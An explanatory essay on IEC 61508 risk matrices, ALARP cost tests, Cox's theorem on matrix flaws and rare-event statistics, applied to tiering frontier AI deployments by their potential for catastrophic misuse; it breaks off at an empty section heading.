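# Risk class matrices and the tiering of frontier AI deployments by catastrophic potential

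## How the IEC 61508 matrix sorts risks into four classes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. A developer can deploy such a model as a hosted service that customers reach over the internet, as a tool for its own staff, or as a file of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that anyone can download and run. After release, the developer can monitor a hosted service for abuse and switch it off, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. Safeguards cost money and turn away legitimate users, so few people want the strictest ones on every product. This has led to interest in tiers, which are levels that each require a set of safeguards. A developer or regulator assigns a model or deployment to a tier according to the harm it could do. The harm of most concern is catastrophic misuse,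 the deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass death or damage of comparable scale. It has never happened, so its likelihood is hard to estimate.

Engineers who protect refineries, railways and power stations have sorted risks into levels for decades, often with a risk class matrix. The rows of this table are bands of likelihood, the columns are bands of severity, and each cell holds a class that indicates how to treat a risk that falls there. A well-known example accompanies IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety.

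### From a hazard to a required risk reduction

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a worldwide federation of national standards committees, first published IEC 61508 in 1998 and revised it in 2010. The standard covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. In a typical system, a pressure sensor, a controller and a valve work together to stop the flow into a tank before the tank bursts. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text for engineering students in Norway, describes functional safety as the part of safety that such active systems provide, rather than passive protection such as dikes and firewalls. Manufacturers use the standard directly to certify products. Committees in particular industries have also written their own versions, including IEC 61511 for process plants and ISO 26262 for cars.

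The fullest account of the matrix is in a late draft of the standard's fifth part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), which defines risk as a measure of the probability and consequence of a specified hazardous event. Where numbers are available, the draft calculates risk as R = f × C, where f is the frequency of the event and C is its consequence. If C is a number of deaths, R is the expected number of deaths per year.

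A frequency is an expected number of events per year and can exceed one, while a probability lies between 0 and 1 and refers to a stated period or attempt. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives an example of each. The probability that a worker in Great Britain dies in an accident at work is less than one in 100,000 per year, and the frequency of major but non-fatal injuries from moving machinery is about 1,500 workers per year. If events arrive independently at a constant frequency f, the probability of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−fT). For rare events this is almost exactly f × T, so an accident with a frequency of one in 100,000 per year has a probability of about 0.0003 over a plant's thirty-year life. This approximation fails for common events. At a frequency of ten events a year, for example, the probability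 of at least one in a year is close to 1.

A risk assessment under IEC 61508 starts from what the standard calls the equipment under control: the tank, machine or train, with its ordinary control system but without any dedicated protection. Analysts list the hazardous events that could arise from it. For each one they estimate the frequency without protection, F_np, and set a tolerable frequency, F_t, for a consequence of that severity. The gap between the two is the necessary risk reduction. If a single protective system has to close the whole gap, its average probability of failing when needed must satisfy

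PFD ≤ F_t / F_np.

In Lundteigen's example, pressure in a tank would exceed the design limit once in five years, and the operator tolerates this once in 10,000 years. The risk must therefore fall by a factor of 2,000, so the protective function may fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, a probability of 0.0005. The operator could also combine a function that fails once in a hundred demands with a second device that fails once in twenty, since 0.01 × 0.05 gives the same 0.0005. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the devices fail independently. If one fault could disable both, the actual probability of failure would be higher.

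The standard then translates the required probability into one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands for functions that are needed rarely differ from those for functions that work often or all the time:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand (needed less than once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (needed once a year or more, or continuously) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
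| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A single function for the tank would need SIL 3. Some industries rule out SIL 4 because they think it unrealistic to build and run a function that reliable, though many railway signalling functions meet it. The SIL represents a probability of failure, but as Lundteigen explains, it also sets how strict the requirements are for hardware architecture, software development, procedures and tools, partly because the calculated probability leaves out some kinds of failure, such as software design faults. Because the SIL determines the safeguards, it is the closest thing in the standard to a tier for an AI deployment. The risk class in the matrix comes earlier in the process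 and indicates whether the risk is tolerable.

The whole procedure depends on F_np. The 1997 draft allows it to be estimated from failure rates in comparable situations, taken from relevant databases, or calculated with predictive methods. All three methods are workable for valves and pumps, which have decades of recorded failures.

### The matrix and its classes

The matrix supplies the tolerable frequency. It has six likelihood categories and four consequence categories. The classes in the table below come from IEC's 1997 draft, and the yearly ranges come from secondary accounts of the standard.

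| Likelihood category | Events per year | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | more than 1 in 1,000 | I | I | I | II |
| Probable | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | I | I | II | III |
| Occasional | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | I | II | III | III |
| Remote | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | II | III | III | IV |
| Improbable | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | III | III | IV | IV |
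| Incredible | less than 1 in 10 million | IV | IV | IV | IV |

The same secondary accounts define a catastrophic consequence as multiple deaths, a critical one as a single death, a marginal one as major injury to one or more people, and a negligible one as minor injury at worst. The draft is less precise, leaving "catastrophic" undefined and suggesting that a critical consequence could be one death, several severe injuries, or both.

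Class I risk is intolerable. Class II is undesirable, and an operator may accept it only if reducing it further is impracticable or the cost would be "grossly disproportionate to the improvement gained". Class III is tolerable "if the cost of risk reduction would exceed the improvement gained". Class IV is negligible. Some versions use harsher wording. A Glasgow lecture slide in Johnson's *IEC 61508 Risk Classes* describes Class I as intolerable "under any circumstance", and the label "unacceptable" is also common. The diagram in IEC's draft, however, allows for "extraordinary circumstances" in the intolerable region.

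The yearly ranges need more caution than the classes, because the 1997 draft attaches no range to any of the six categories. Its only figure is a suggestion that "frequent" could mean more than ten events a year, which is 10,000 times the threshold in the secondary accounts. If an industry adopted that figure and kept the tenfold steps between categories, the table of classes would stay the same, but Class I would cover catastrophic events expected more than once in ten years, instead of more than once in 100,000 years under the usual ranges.

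The ranges also fit poorly with the verbal definitions that usually accompany them. Those definitions describe an "occasional" event as one that happens once in a system's lifetime, but at a rate of one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 per year, a single installation would have to run for at least 10,000 years before one would be expected. The definition matches the range only for a large fleet. A thousand installations running for thirty years accumulate 30,000 installation-years, in which between 0.3 and three such events would be expected.

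Analysts use the matrix twice. They first look up the unprotected frequency, F_np, to see whether the equipment needs protection, and later look up the frequency that remains with the protection in place. IEC's class definitions refer to the remaining risk. An AI developer could likewise assign a tier based on what a model would enable without safeguards or on what it enables with them, and might reach quite different answers.

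### ALARP, with a costed example

Classes II and III rest on a rule from British safety law that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The rule divides risks into three regions. In the top region, no ordinary benefit justifies the risk. In the bottom region, the risk is so small that the regulator need not ask for further improvement, although the operator must keep it there. In the middle region, where Classes II and III lie, the operator may run the risk for its benefits but must keep reducing it until a further reduction would cost too much for the safety gained.

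How much is too much depends on where in the region the risk lies. Near the top, according to IEC, even spending in gross disproportion to the benefit is justified. Near the bottom, a plain balance of costs and benefits will do. British practice puts the test into a formula. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry document that summarises HSE's view, allows an operator to reject a measure if

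costs / benefits > 1 × DF,

where DF is a "disproportion factor" that starts at 1 and rises with the circumstances of the case.

In an invented example, an explosion at a plant would kill 100 people and has a frequency of five in a million per year. The likelihood is "remote" and the consequence catastrophic, so the risk is Class II. A second shut-off valve would cut the frequency tenfold, to five in ten million per year. That reduction of 4.5 in a million per year would avert 0.00045 expected deaths per year, or 0.018 over the plant's remaining life of forty years. If the operator values each death averted at £2 million and counts no other losses from the explosion, the benefit is £36,000. The valve costs £150,000, a little over four times the benefit. A disproportion factor of 10 would require the operator to fit the valve at any cost up to £360,000, but with a factor of 3 the operator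 could refuse.

Once the valve is in place, the likelihood is "improbable" and the risk is Class III. Another tenfold cut would be worth only £3,600, and under the Class III test the operator may decline any measure that costs more than that.

The example shows that applying ALARP requires an accurate estimate of likelihood. Every step, from assigning the class to valuing the valve, uses the frequency, so an error in the frequency affects every result. If the true figure were five in 100,000, the valve would be worth £360,000 and the plant would be in Class I, where the cost of reducing a risk does not justify accepting it. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* likewise compares the net sacrifice with the benefits of risk reduction relative to a baseline risk, which therefore has to be known.

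### An example in an annex

A company can comply with IEC 61508 without using a risk matrix. In the first edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety related systems* (1998), the matrix appeared in Annex B of Part 5, and the foreword described the annexes as "for information only". The second edition of that part, published by IEC under the same title in 2010, moved the matrix to Annex C, also informative, and changed the table's heading from "Risk classification of accidents" to "Example of risk classification of accidents". The introduction states that the standard does not mandate any way of determining a safety integrity level, and the annexes describe several alternatives, including purely quantitative methods and decision diagrams called risk graphs.

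According to a note under the table in the 1997 draft, the class assigned to each cell depends on the sector, as do the frequencies behind words such as "probable". The table is "an example of how such a table could be populated", and the note states explicitly that it is not a specification for future use. IEC expected each sector to build its own table through discussion among regulators, those who produce the risk and those exposed to it, taking social, political and economic factors into account.

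Offshore oil and gas companies, in Lundteigen's account, often tolerate the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes or the main support structure, no more than once in 10,000 years. Because several kinds of event could cause such a loss, they typically hold each one to a limit ten times stricter. Lundteigen also gives a five-point likelihood scale for use in workshops. Level 3 is for an event that people can imagine but have not yet experienced, level 2 for one that has never occurred and "seems very unlikely", and level 1 for one that is extremely unlikely. Catastrophic misuse of AI could go on any of these three levels, which differ only in how unlikely the event is said to be.

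A third edition is close to publication. Voting on the final text of Part 5, which IEC lists under the same title with the date 2026, closed on 13 November 2026, but the document was still in development in early December. The 61508 Association, an industry group that promotes the standard, expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition is unlikely to change the status of the matrix, because the draft that IEC circulated for voting in 2025 keeps the table as an example in an informative annex, and the listed changes to Part 5 are updated references and alignment with the other parts.

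In its scope, the new edition of IEC 61508 sets no requirements for "malevolent action arising from a security risk" outside the hazard and risk analysis phase, and it refers readers to separate security standards. Analysts must therefore consider attackers when they list hazards, but the requirements that follow concern equipment failure. Unlike failing equipment, an attacker can choose the most damaging moment to act and try again after a repair.

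### The catastrophic column

To tier AI deployments by their potential for catastrophic misuse is to work in a single column of the matrix. Severity is already fixed at its highest category, so likelihood alone sets the class. Read from "frequent" down to "incredible", the column runs I, I, I, II, III, IV. With the usual yearly ranges, its boundaries are:

| Boundary | Frequency per year |
|---|---|
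| Class I to Class II | one in 100,000 |
| Class II to Class III | one in a million |
| Class III to Class IV | one in ten million |

These frequencies are for an event, not for each person at risk. The Class I boundary allows one accident with multiple deaths in 100,000 years across everything being assessed. If each worker in a workforce of 30 million instead had a one in 100,000 chance of dying at work each year, there would be about 300 deaths every year.

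That last qualification leaves the unit of assessment open. If the unit is one deployment, a hundred deployments at one in a million per year would each fall on the boundary between Class II and Class III, while their combined frequency, one in 10,000 per year, would be well inside Class I. The 2025 draft addresses a similar problem for workers exposed to several hazards. It lets analysts either add up all the risks to the most exposed person or set an overall target and give each safety function a percentage of it. An AI regulator could likewise divide an industry-wide target among deployments, but it would first have to decide how many deployments share the target, and then revise the shares as new models appear.

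The column is also narrow, with a factor of only 100 separating intolerable frequencies from negligible ones. If an assessor estimates a frequency of one in a million and could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the range covers all of Classes II and III and touches both I and IV. That error would be large for a pressure vessel with a long service record, but an estimate that close would be remarkably good for an event that has never occurred. Within the column, a given frequency also gets the same class whether it was drawn from thousands of plant-years or guessed in a meeting, although Lundteigen notes that newer definitions of risk put more weight on how much the assessor knows.

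In this matrix, "catastrophic" means only multiple deaths, so a boiler explosion that kills two people belongs in the same column as a pandemic that kills ten million. At a frequency of five in ten million per year, both are Class III, even though the explosion's expected harm is one death in a million years and the pandemic's is five deaths every year. The categories distinguish severity only up to the scale of ordinary industrial accidents, so they miss all the differences that matter for catastrophic misuse.

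For accidents that could kill many people at once, the 2025 draft describes a plot of the frequency F of accidents against the number of deaths N. The limit is usually a straight line on logarithmic scales, and its slope reflects how averse an organisation is to large accidents. Suppose a regulator tolerates accidents with ten or more deaths once in 10,000 years. With a slope of −1, it would tolerate accidents with a thousand or more deaths once in a million years; with a slope of −2, once in 100 million years. For ten million or more deaths, even a slope of −1 gives a limit of once in ten billion years. A matrix for frontier AI could similarly divide "catastrophic" into several columns, each with its own limits. That would fix the severity axis but require still smaller frequencies on the other axis.

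## What the mathematics of risk matrices shows

A risk matrix can rank risks wrongly even if the analyst knows every frequency, however small, and every death toll exactly, and everyone reads the likelihood words in the same way. This is because the matrix cuts two continuous quantities into bands and gives one class to everything in a cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, worked out the consequences of this banding, and most later criticism of matrices starts from that paper. The criticism bears directly on AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists consequence–likelihood matrices among the common techniques for combining qualitative ratings.

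### Cox's conditions and theorem

Cox's argument uses a matrix whose axes both run from 0 to 1, with probability on one and consequence on the other, and defines risk as their product. All points with the same risk n then lie on the curve y = n/x, which slopes down from upper left to lower right. The edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so no edge can follow such a curve, and no matrix can reproduce the true ranking exactly. Cox therefore asks for less. If red marks the highest class and green the lowest, a sensible matrix should meet three conditions, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains for a general audience:

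- Weak consistency: every point in a red cell has a higher risk than every point in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a line rising from a green cell to a red one must cross a cell of some other colour, so that a slight worsening cannot take a risk straight from the lowest class to the highest.
- Consistent colouring: equal risks get equal colours. Since this is impossible everywhere, Cox demands it only of red and green, and lets the colours in between absorb the mismatches.

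Weak consistency alone rules out a red cell that shares an edge with a green one. The curve of equal risk through the midpoint of the shared edge slopes downwards, so part of the green cell lies above it and part of the red cell lies below it. Some green points therefore have a higher risk than some red ones. A similar argument rules out red cells in the bottom row and the left-hand column. The curve for a very small risk runs close to both axes and passes through the green corner cell and every other cell along those two edges. If one of these other cells were red, part of it would lie below the curve and part of the green corner cell would lie above it.

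Together, the three conditions imply Cox's theorem, which states that every cell in the bottom row and left-hand column must be green and that no cell in the second row or second column may be red. In outline, cells along these two edges cannot be red because they contain some of the same small risks as the green corner cell, and the other two conditions then leave only green. A red cell in the second row or column would touch a green one, which the conditions forbid. With three colours, this permits exactly one 3×3 matrix (five green cells, three yellow and one red) and exactly one 4×4 matrix (seven green, five yellow and four red). *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives two possibilities for a 5×5 matrix.

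Even the permitted matrices rank some risks wrongly. In the 3×3 version, an event with probability 0.95 and consequence 0.3 is green, with a risk of 0.285, while an event that scores 0.35 on both axes is yellow, with a risk of only 0.12. In the bottom row, a one-in-four chance of the worst possible outcome is also green, which is a worse error for anyone concerned with catastrophe. Many matrices in use fall short of even this standard. A summary in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that most of the papers examined in one review assigned colours inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

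The theorem's proof does not cover the IEC matrix, because it needs severities that run down to zero and the least harm in the IEC example is a minor injury. But an analyst can check weak consistency directly by comparing the smallest Class I risk with the largest Class IV risk. If a major injury counts as a tenth of a death, the smallest Class I risk is an accident that kills two people once in 100,000 years, or 0.00002 expected deaths per year. Class IV includes every catastrophic event with a frequency below one in ten million per year. If no accident can kill more than 200 people, all of these events stay below 0.00002 expected deaths per year, and the matrix is weakly consistent. An event that could kill 10,000 people can exceed that figure by a factor of almost fifty and still be Class IV. The IEC matrix is therefore coherent for most industrial plants, but it fails weak consistency,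 the weakest of Cox's conditions, at the scale of catastrophic misuse.

### The severity ceiling

A risk matrix can give very different risks the same rating, which Cox calls "range compression". He estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Some compression is unavoidable. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* points out that when both axes rise in tenfold steps, the risks within a single cell can differ by a factor of 100.

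The catastrophic column of the IEC matrix has no upper limit, so a single cell can cover a much wider range of expected harm. An explosion that kills two people and a pandemic that kills ten million can both fall in the "improbable" catastrophic cell. If the explosion's probability is at the bottom of that band and the pandemic's is at the top, the pandemic's expected harm is 50 million times greater.

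This ceiling on severity can also reverse a ranking:

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per event | 10,000 | 1 |
| Events per year | 5 in ten million | 5 in 100,000 |
| Likelihood category | Improbable | Occasional |
| Consequence category | Catastrophic | Critical |
| Class | III (tolerable) | II (undesirable) |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

Risk A has 100 times the expected deaths of Risk B but gets the milder class. Its frequency is 100 times lower, which moves it down two rows. Its death toll is 10,000 times higher, but this moves it only one column, because "multiple deaths" is the last column.

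An open-ended band on the likelihood axis causes the same problem. In an example that Krisper takes from Cox, one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under the US military standard MIL-STD-882C, both would arguably be in the top frequency category, so their ratings would depend only on severity. The ten-pound spill would get the higher rating, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

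Severity scales for AI differ in where the top band starts. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the top band for physical harm starts at a million deaths. This higher threshold groups a much narrower range of severities in the top band, but a disaster that kills a million people still gets the same rating as one that kills a hundred million.

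Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that a risk cannot be ranked until the decision maker has said how bad each outcome would be, and that colours chosen by anyone else are meaningless. This is a fair criticism of treating expected deaths (R = f × C) as the only correct measure, but it does not justify ranking B above A. To put B first, a decision maker would have to regard 10,000 deaths in one event as less than 100 times as bad as a single death, whereas regulators who depart from expected deaths usually do so to give large accidents extra weight.

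### When the worst events are the rarest

Cox's most serious charge concerns sets of risks in which frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that severe events are rare and mild ones common. A matrix can then do worse than chance. The example, which Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, also describe, uses a 2×2 matrix and risks that all lie on the line

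frequency = z − severity.

Suppose that the frequency and severity of every risk add up to 0.75, and that each axis changes from "low" to "high" at 0.5. If a risk's severity is between 0.25 and 0.5, its frequency is in the same range. Both ratings are low, so the matrix rates the risk low, and its frequency times its severity is between 0.125 and 0.141. Every other risk has one high rating and one low rating, so the matrix rates it medium, but its product is below 0.125. Every "medium" risk is therefore smaller than every "low" one, and using the matrix to pick the larger of the two would always give the wrong answer, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

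The numbers are artificial, but the pattern is common. Cox warns, in a passage quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018), that a mix of rare, severe events and frequent, mild ones may be normal in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues say one reason is that organisations work hardest to prevent the most serious events, which makes those events rarer.

Both points apply to the misuse of AI. Fraud takes little skill, pays well and harms a few people at a time. An attack meant to kill millions would need rare expertise, materials and a long series of successful steps, and few people want to carry one out. Developers and governments also concentrate their safeguards on the worst uses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes roughly this pattern. It finds that current pressures are greatest in misuse and crime, information integrity and critical systems, and it describes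 catastrophic risks in terms of their potentially severe consequences.

Restricting attention to catastrophic misuse does not remove the problem, because likelihood alone sets the class within the catastrophic column. The figures below are invented, with deaths rising a hundredfold at each step and frequency falling tenfold:

| Deaths per event | Events per year | Class | Expected deaths per year |
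|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 in 100,000 | I | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 5 in a million | II | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 5 in ten million | III | 0.05 |
| 10 million | 5 in 100 million | IV | 0.5 |

The classes are in exactly the reverse order of expected deaths. The last risk has a thousand times the expected deaths of the first, yet it is the only one that an operator could treat as negligible. The order depends on how steeply frequency falls as deaths rise. If a hundredfold increase in deaths made an attack more than a hundred times rarer, the classes and the expected deaths would be in the same order. Nobody knows how steeply frequency falls for AI misuse, so nobody can say whether a single catastrophic column would rank its risks correctly or backwards.

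### A test on blood transfusions

Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether Cox's worry mattered for real hazards. They chose twelve infections transmitted by blood transfusion, because Canadian health agencies had estimated how common each one was and because the worst were likely to be the rarest. The prevalence figures covered 1987 to 1996 and came mostly from blood donors. Frequencies ranged from less than one in a million for HTLV, a virus that can cause leukaemia, to 0.9 for Epstein-Barr virus. They gave each infection a severity score between 10 and 100,000, using criteria from Britain's National Health Service, and multiplied frequency by severity to get a risk value. They then placed all twelve in a matrix with logarithmic bands and compared its colours with the risk values.

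Frequency and severity had a rank correlation of −0.81, the kind of negative relationship Cox had warned about. The matrix also compressed the range of risks, placing values from 0.003 to 3 in the same "low" class. But it never put an infection in a higher class than one with a greater risk value. Epstein-Barr virus, for example, was medium with a value of 90, well above every infection in the low class.

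To produce a reversal, the researchers had to fit a curve to the twelve infections and generate four more points in a gap where they had no observations. Two of these points were rated medium risk with values of 0.21 and 0.5, while TT virus, a common and mostly harmless infection, was rated low with an observed value of 3. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that Cox's concern was valid but limited in practice for these data, and they advised against abandoning matrices.

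This is some reassurance, though not much for AI. The severity scores were judgements on an arbitrary scale, and the sample contained no high risks, probably because blood services had already dealt with them. The ranges also favoured the matrix, because frequency varied by a factor of about a million and severity by only 10,000, so the common infections carried the larger risks. HIV had the highest severity score, but its risk still came to only 0.1. The severity of catastrophic misuse could vary by a factor of a million within a single column of the IEC matrix.

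### Splitting a hazard and costing a safeguard

The class of a risk also depends on how finely the analyst describes it. Suppose a catastrophic attack aided by a given model has a frequency of five in a million per year. That likelihood is "remote", so the risk is Class II. If the analyst divides the attack into ten equally likely scenarios, such as one for each pathogen, each has a frequency of five in ten million and is Class III. With a hundred scenarios, each is Class IV, or negligible, although the total danger to the public has not changed.

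The Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting" and says that no single level of description is correct. It also warns that experts who know the layout of a matrix may lean, consciously or not, towards estimates that attract less scrutiny from managers. A developer whose tier depended on the result would have an incentive to list many narrow scenarios. Even a developer acting in good faith would find splitting hard to avoid, because a careful analysis of misuse should produce a detailed list of scenarios.

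An analyst can assign a risk class knowing only which tenfold frequency band an event falls in, but the cost tests in Classes II and III require the frequency itself. For an event that would kill 10,000 people, with each death valued at £2 million, eliminating the risk for forty years is worth £80,000 at the bottom of the "improbable" band and £800,000 at the top. The class is the same in both cases, so an analyst cannot use it to decide whether a £300,000 safeguard is worth buying. An analyst who can decide already knows the frequency, and could have calculated the expected harm without a matrix.

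Decisions based on the class alone can also waste money. Cutting the frequency of this event from 1.1 to 0.9 in a million per year moves it from Class II to Class III and averts 0.002 expected deaths per year. Cutting it from 0.9 to 0.11 in a million averts almost four times as many but leaves the class unchanged. This is one reason Cox thinks the categories of a matrix cannot guide how to allocate resources effectively.

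### What better design can repair

Defenders of matrices accept much of this. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, lists many limitations in *What's right with risk matrices?* and agrees with Cox's conclusions. But Talbot objects that the matrices in most critical articles are poorly designed, and that hardly anyone uses a 2×2 matrix in practice.

The most effective improvement is to use logarithmic scales on both axes. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) proposed them to alleviate some of the faults of linear scales. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2016) summarises the recommendations of Duijm (2015), who also favours them. Since log(f × C) = log f + log C, the curves of equal risk become straight diagonals. The International Maritime Organization uses this in its safety guidelines, where analysts give each frequency and each severity an index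 and add the two; the sum represents the logarithm of the risk. The addition is legitimate because each step in an index stands for a fixed ratio. This answers Krisper's complaint that many scoring schemes do arithmetic on ranks that have no numerical meaning.

If both axes use tenfold bands and each diagonal is a separate class, ranking errors are limited. Each cell spans a factor of 100 and neighbouring classes overlap by a factor of ten, so two risks in neighbouring classes can be in the wrong order only if they differ by less than a factor of ten. Risks two or more classes apart are always in the right order.

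That guarantee holds only if every band has an upper limit, so the severity scale needs more columns. In the IEC matrix, the boundary between Class I and Class II for a single death is one in 10,000 per year. If expected deaths at the boundary stay constant, the limit for 10,000 deaths is one in 100 million per year. Risk A in the earlier table is then well inside Class I and Risk B remains in Class II, so the matrix no longer reverses their order. But the limit for ten million deaths is one in 100 billion per year, which is again too low to check against any conceivable record.

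Some organisations make a smaller change. Def Stan 00-56 Issue 2, a British military standard, follows the IEC matrix in every cell but one. It puts an "incredible" catastrophe in the third class rather than the fourth. This keeps every catastrophic risk out of the lowest class but still ranks Risk A below Risk B.

Adding severity columns can also split the probability of harm so that no single column reaches the threshold for a warning. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) illustrates this with weather forecasters who issue a warning when the probability of a severity category reaches 10%. A forecast of 9% each for moderate, severe and extreme rain produces no warning, even though it gives a 27% chance of at least moderate rain, while a forecast of 11% for moderate rain and nothing worse does produce one. Taggart and Wilke propose defining the categories as "moderate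 or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme", estimating a probability for each, and issuing the highest warning that results. For catastrophic misuse, the equivalent is to estimate the frequency of attacks with at least a thousand deaths, at least a million, and so on, as on an F–N plot.

Nested categories prevent an analyst from diluting a risk across severity bands, but not from dividing it into scenarios. Preventing such division requires a separate rule that analysts add up the frequencies of all scenarios before they look up the class. Better scales do not remove the need for a cost test either. Duijm goes further and prefers a continuous diagram that shows each risk as a point, with a box around it for the uncertainty. Because the diagram has no cells, it avoids range compression, but it also has no classes, so anyone who wants tiers has to draw the boundaries again.

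Risk matrices can also be defended as an aid to discussion and judgement. Talbot values them for keeping workshops on track and starting a robust discussion, which can be more useful than the rating itself. Vatanpour and colleagues think a matrix can inform a decision but should not drive it. They cite Ball and Watt (2013), who stress that the best use of resources depends on far more than likelihood and consequence. The mathematical objections do not apply to this limited use, since people can learn from discussing where a risk belongs even if the rating has no consequences. In AI tiering, however, the rating does have consequences because the tier determines the safeguards.

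Screening demands more of a matrix than discussion does, because the matrix must never discard a large risk. The IEC example fails this requirement. It would rate an attack that would kill ten million people as negligible if its annual probability were five in 100 million. The Ministry of Defence recommends matrices for an early, coarse sift but not as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues, which should go forward for detailed study. If an AI developer followed that advice, every deployment that could plausibly contribute to mass death would go forward on severity alone. The sift would separate these deployments from harmless ones but would not show which of them need the strictest safeguards.

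## What operating records can say about catastrophes that have not happened

An analyst choosing among the deployments that pass a severity screen needs to estimate how likely a catastrophe is with each one, and the operating record is the obvious source. This works well for common events. A pump that fails six times in 300 demands has a failure probability of about 2% per demand. If the pump has never failed, the same division gives zero, which is almost certainly too low, so statisticians instead calculate an upper bound, the highest frequency that is still plausible after so long without an event.

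### The rule of three

Suppose that events arrive independently at a constant frequency f. The probability of seeing none in n years is e^(−fn). The 95% upper bound is the frequency at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−fn) = 0.05, so f = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Language models came into wide use with the release of ChatGPT four years ago, and nobody has yet caused mass death with one. The upper bound on the frequency of catastrophic misuse is therefore about 3/4, or 0.75 per year. The top row of the IEC matrix, "frequent", covers everything above one in 1,000 per year, and the bound is still far above that threshold.

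This does not mean that catastrophic misuse is frequent. Four clean years are also what one would expect if the true frequency were one in a billion. The record is simply too short to tell these cases apart, and no feasible extension of it would help much:

| Category or class to rule out | Lowest frequency in it, per year | Event-free years needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Frequent" | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
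| Class I | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Class II | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| Class III | 1 in ten million | 30 million |

Leaving Class I would take about 300,000 years without an event, and conditions would have to stay the same throughout. Even at 50% confidence, where the bound is 0.69/n, it would take about 69,000 years.

A single event, however, would be enough to put the risk in Class I. If one attack had occurred in the past four years, the 95% lower bound on the frequency would be about 0.013 per year, more than a thousand times the Class I boundary. An operating record can therefore quickly show that a catastrophic risk is intolerable, but not that it is tolerable.

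### The limits of reliability claims for software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Civil aviation rules required that catastrophic failures of some systems occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that this requirement is reasonable, because even if 1,000 aircraft meet it and fly for thirty years, there is still roughly a one-in-ten chance that one of them will suffer such a failure. However, it is difficult to demonstrate that a system meets the requirement.

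They considered an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and then watches a system run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The system therefore has a 50:50 chance of lasting as long again as it has already lasted. An observer would have to see a billion hours of perfect operation, or about 114,000 years, to expect a median of another billion hours before the next failure. Applied to catastrophic misuse, the formula gives a one-in-five chance of an event in the coming year, since four years have passed without one. Few people would accept that forecast, which is mostly a product of the assumed ignorance because four years of data do little to correct it.

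Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion from the time testing would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years. Fixing faults as they are found does not make the method practical. They extrapolated the improvement of one experimental program and found that 23 faults would have to be removed before it met the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

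Real projects show the same diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a command and control system in which nearly twelve times as much testing increased the mean time to failure less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

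According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 7 of the IEC 61508 standard acknowledges that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their basic message still valid after twenty years, but they objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on claims, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The reliability an engineer can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the budget for testing. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that if engineers cannot show that a system meets a requirement, society can deploy it with limited confidence, refuse to deploy it, or set a weaker requirement and openly treat that as a political decision about acceptable risk.

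### Pooling, prior evidence and staged release

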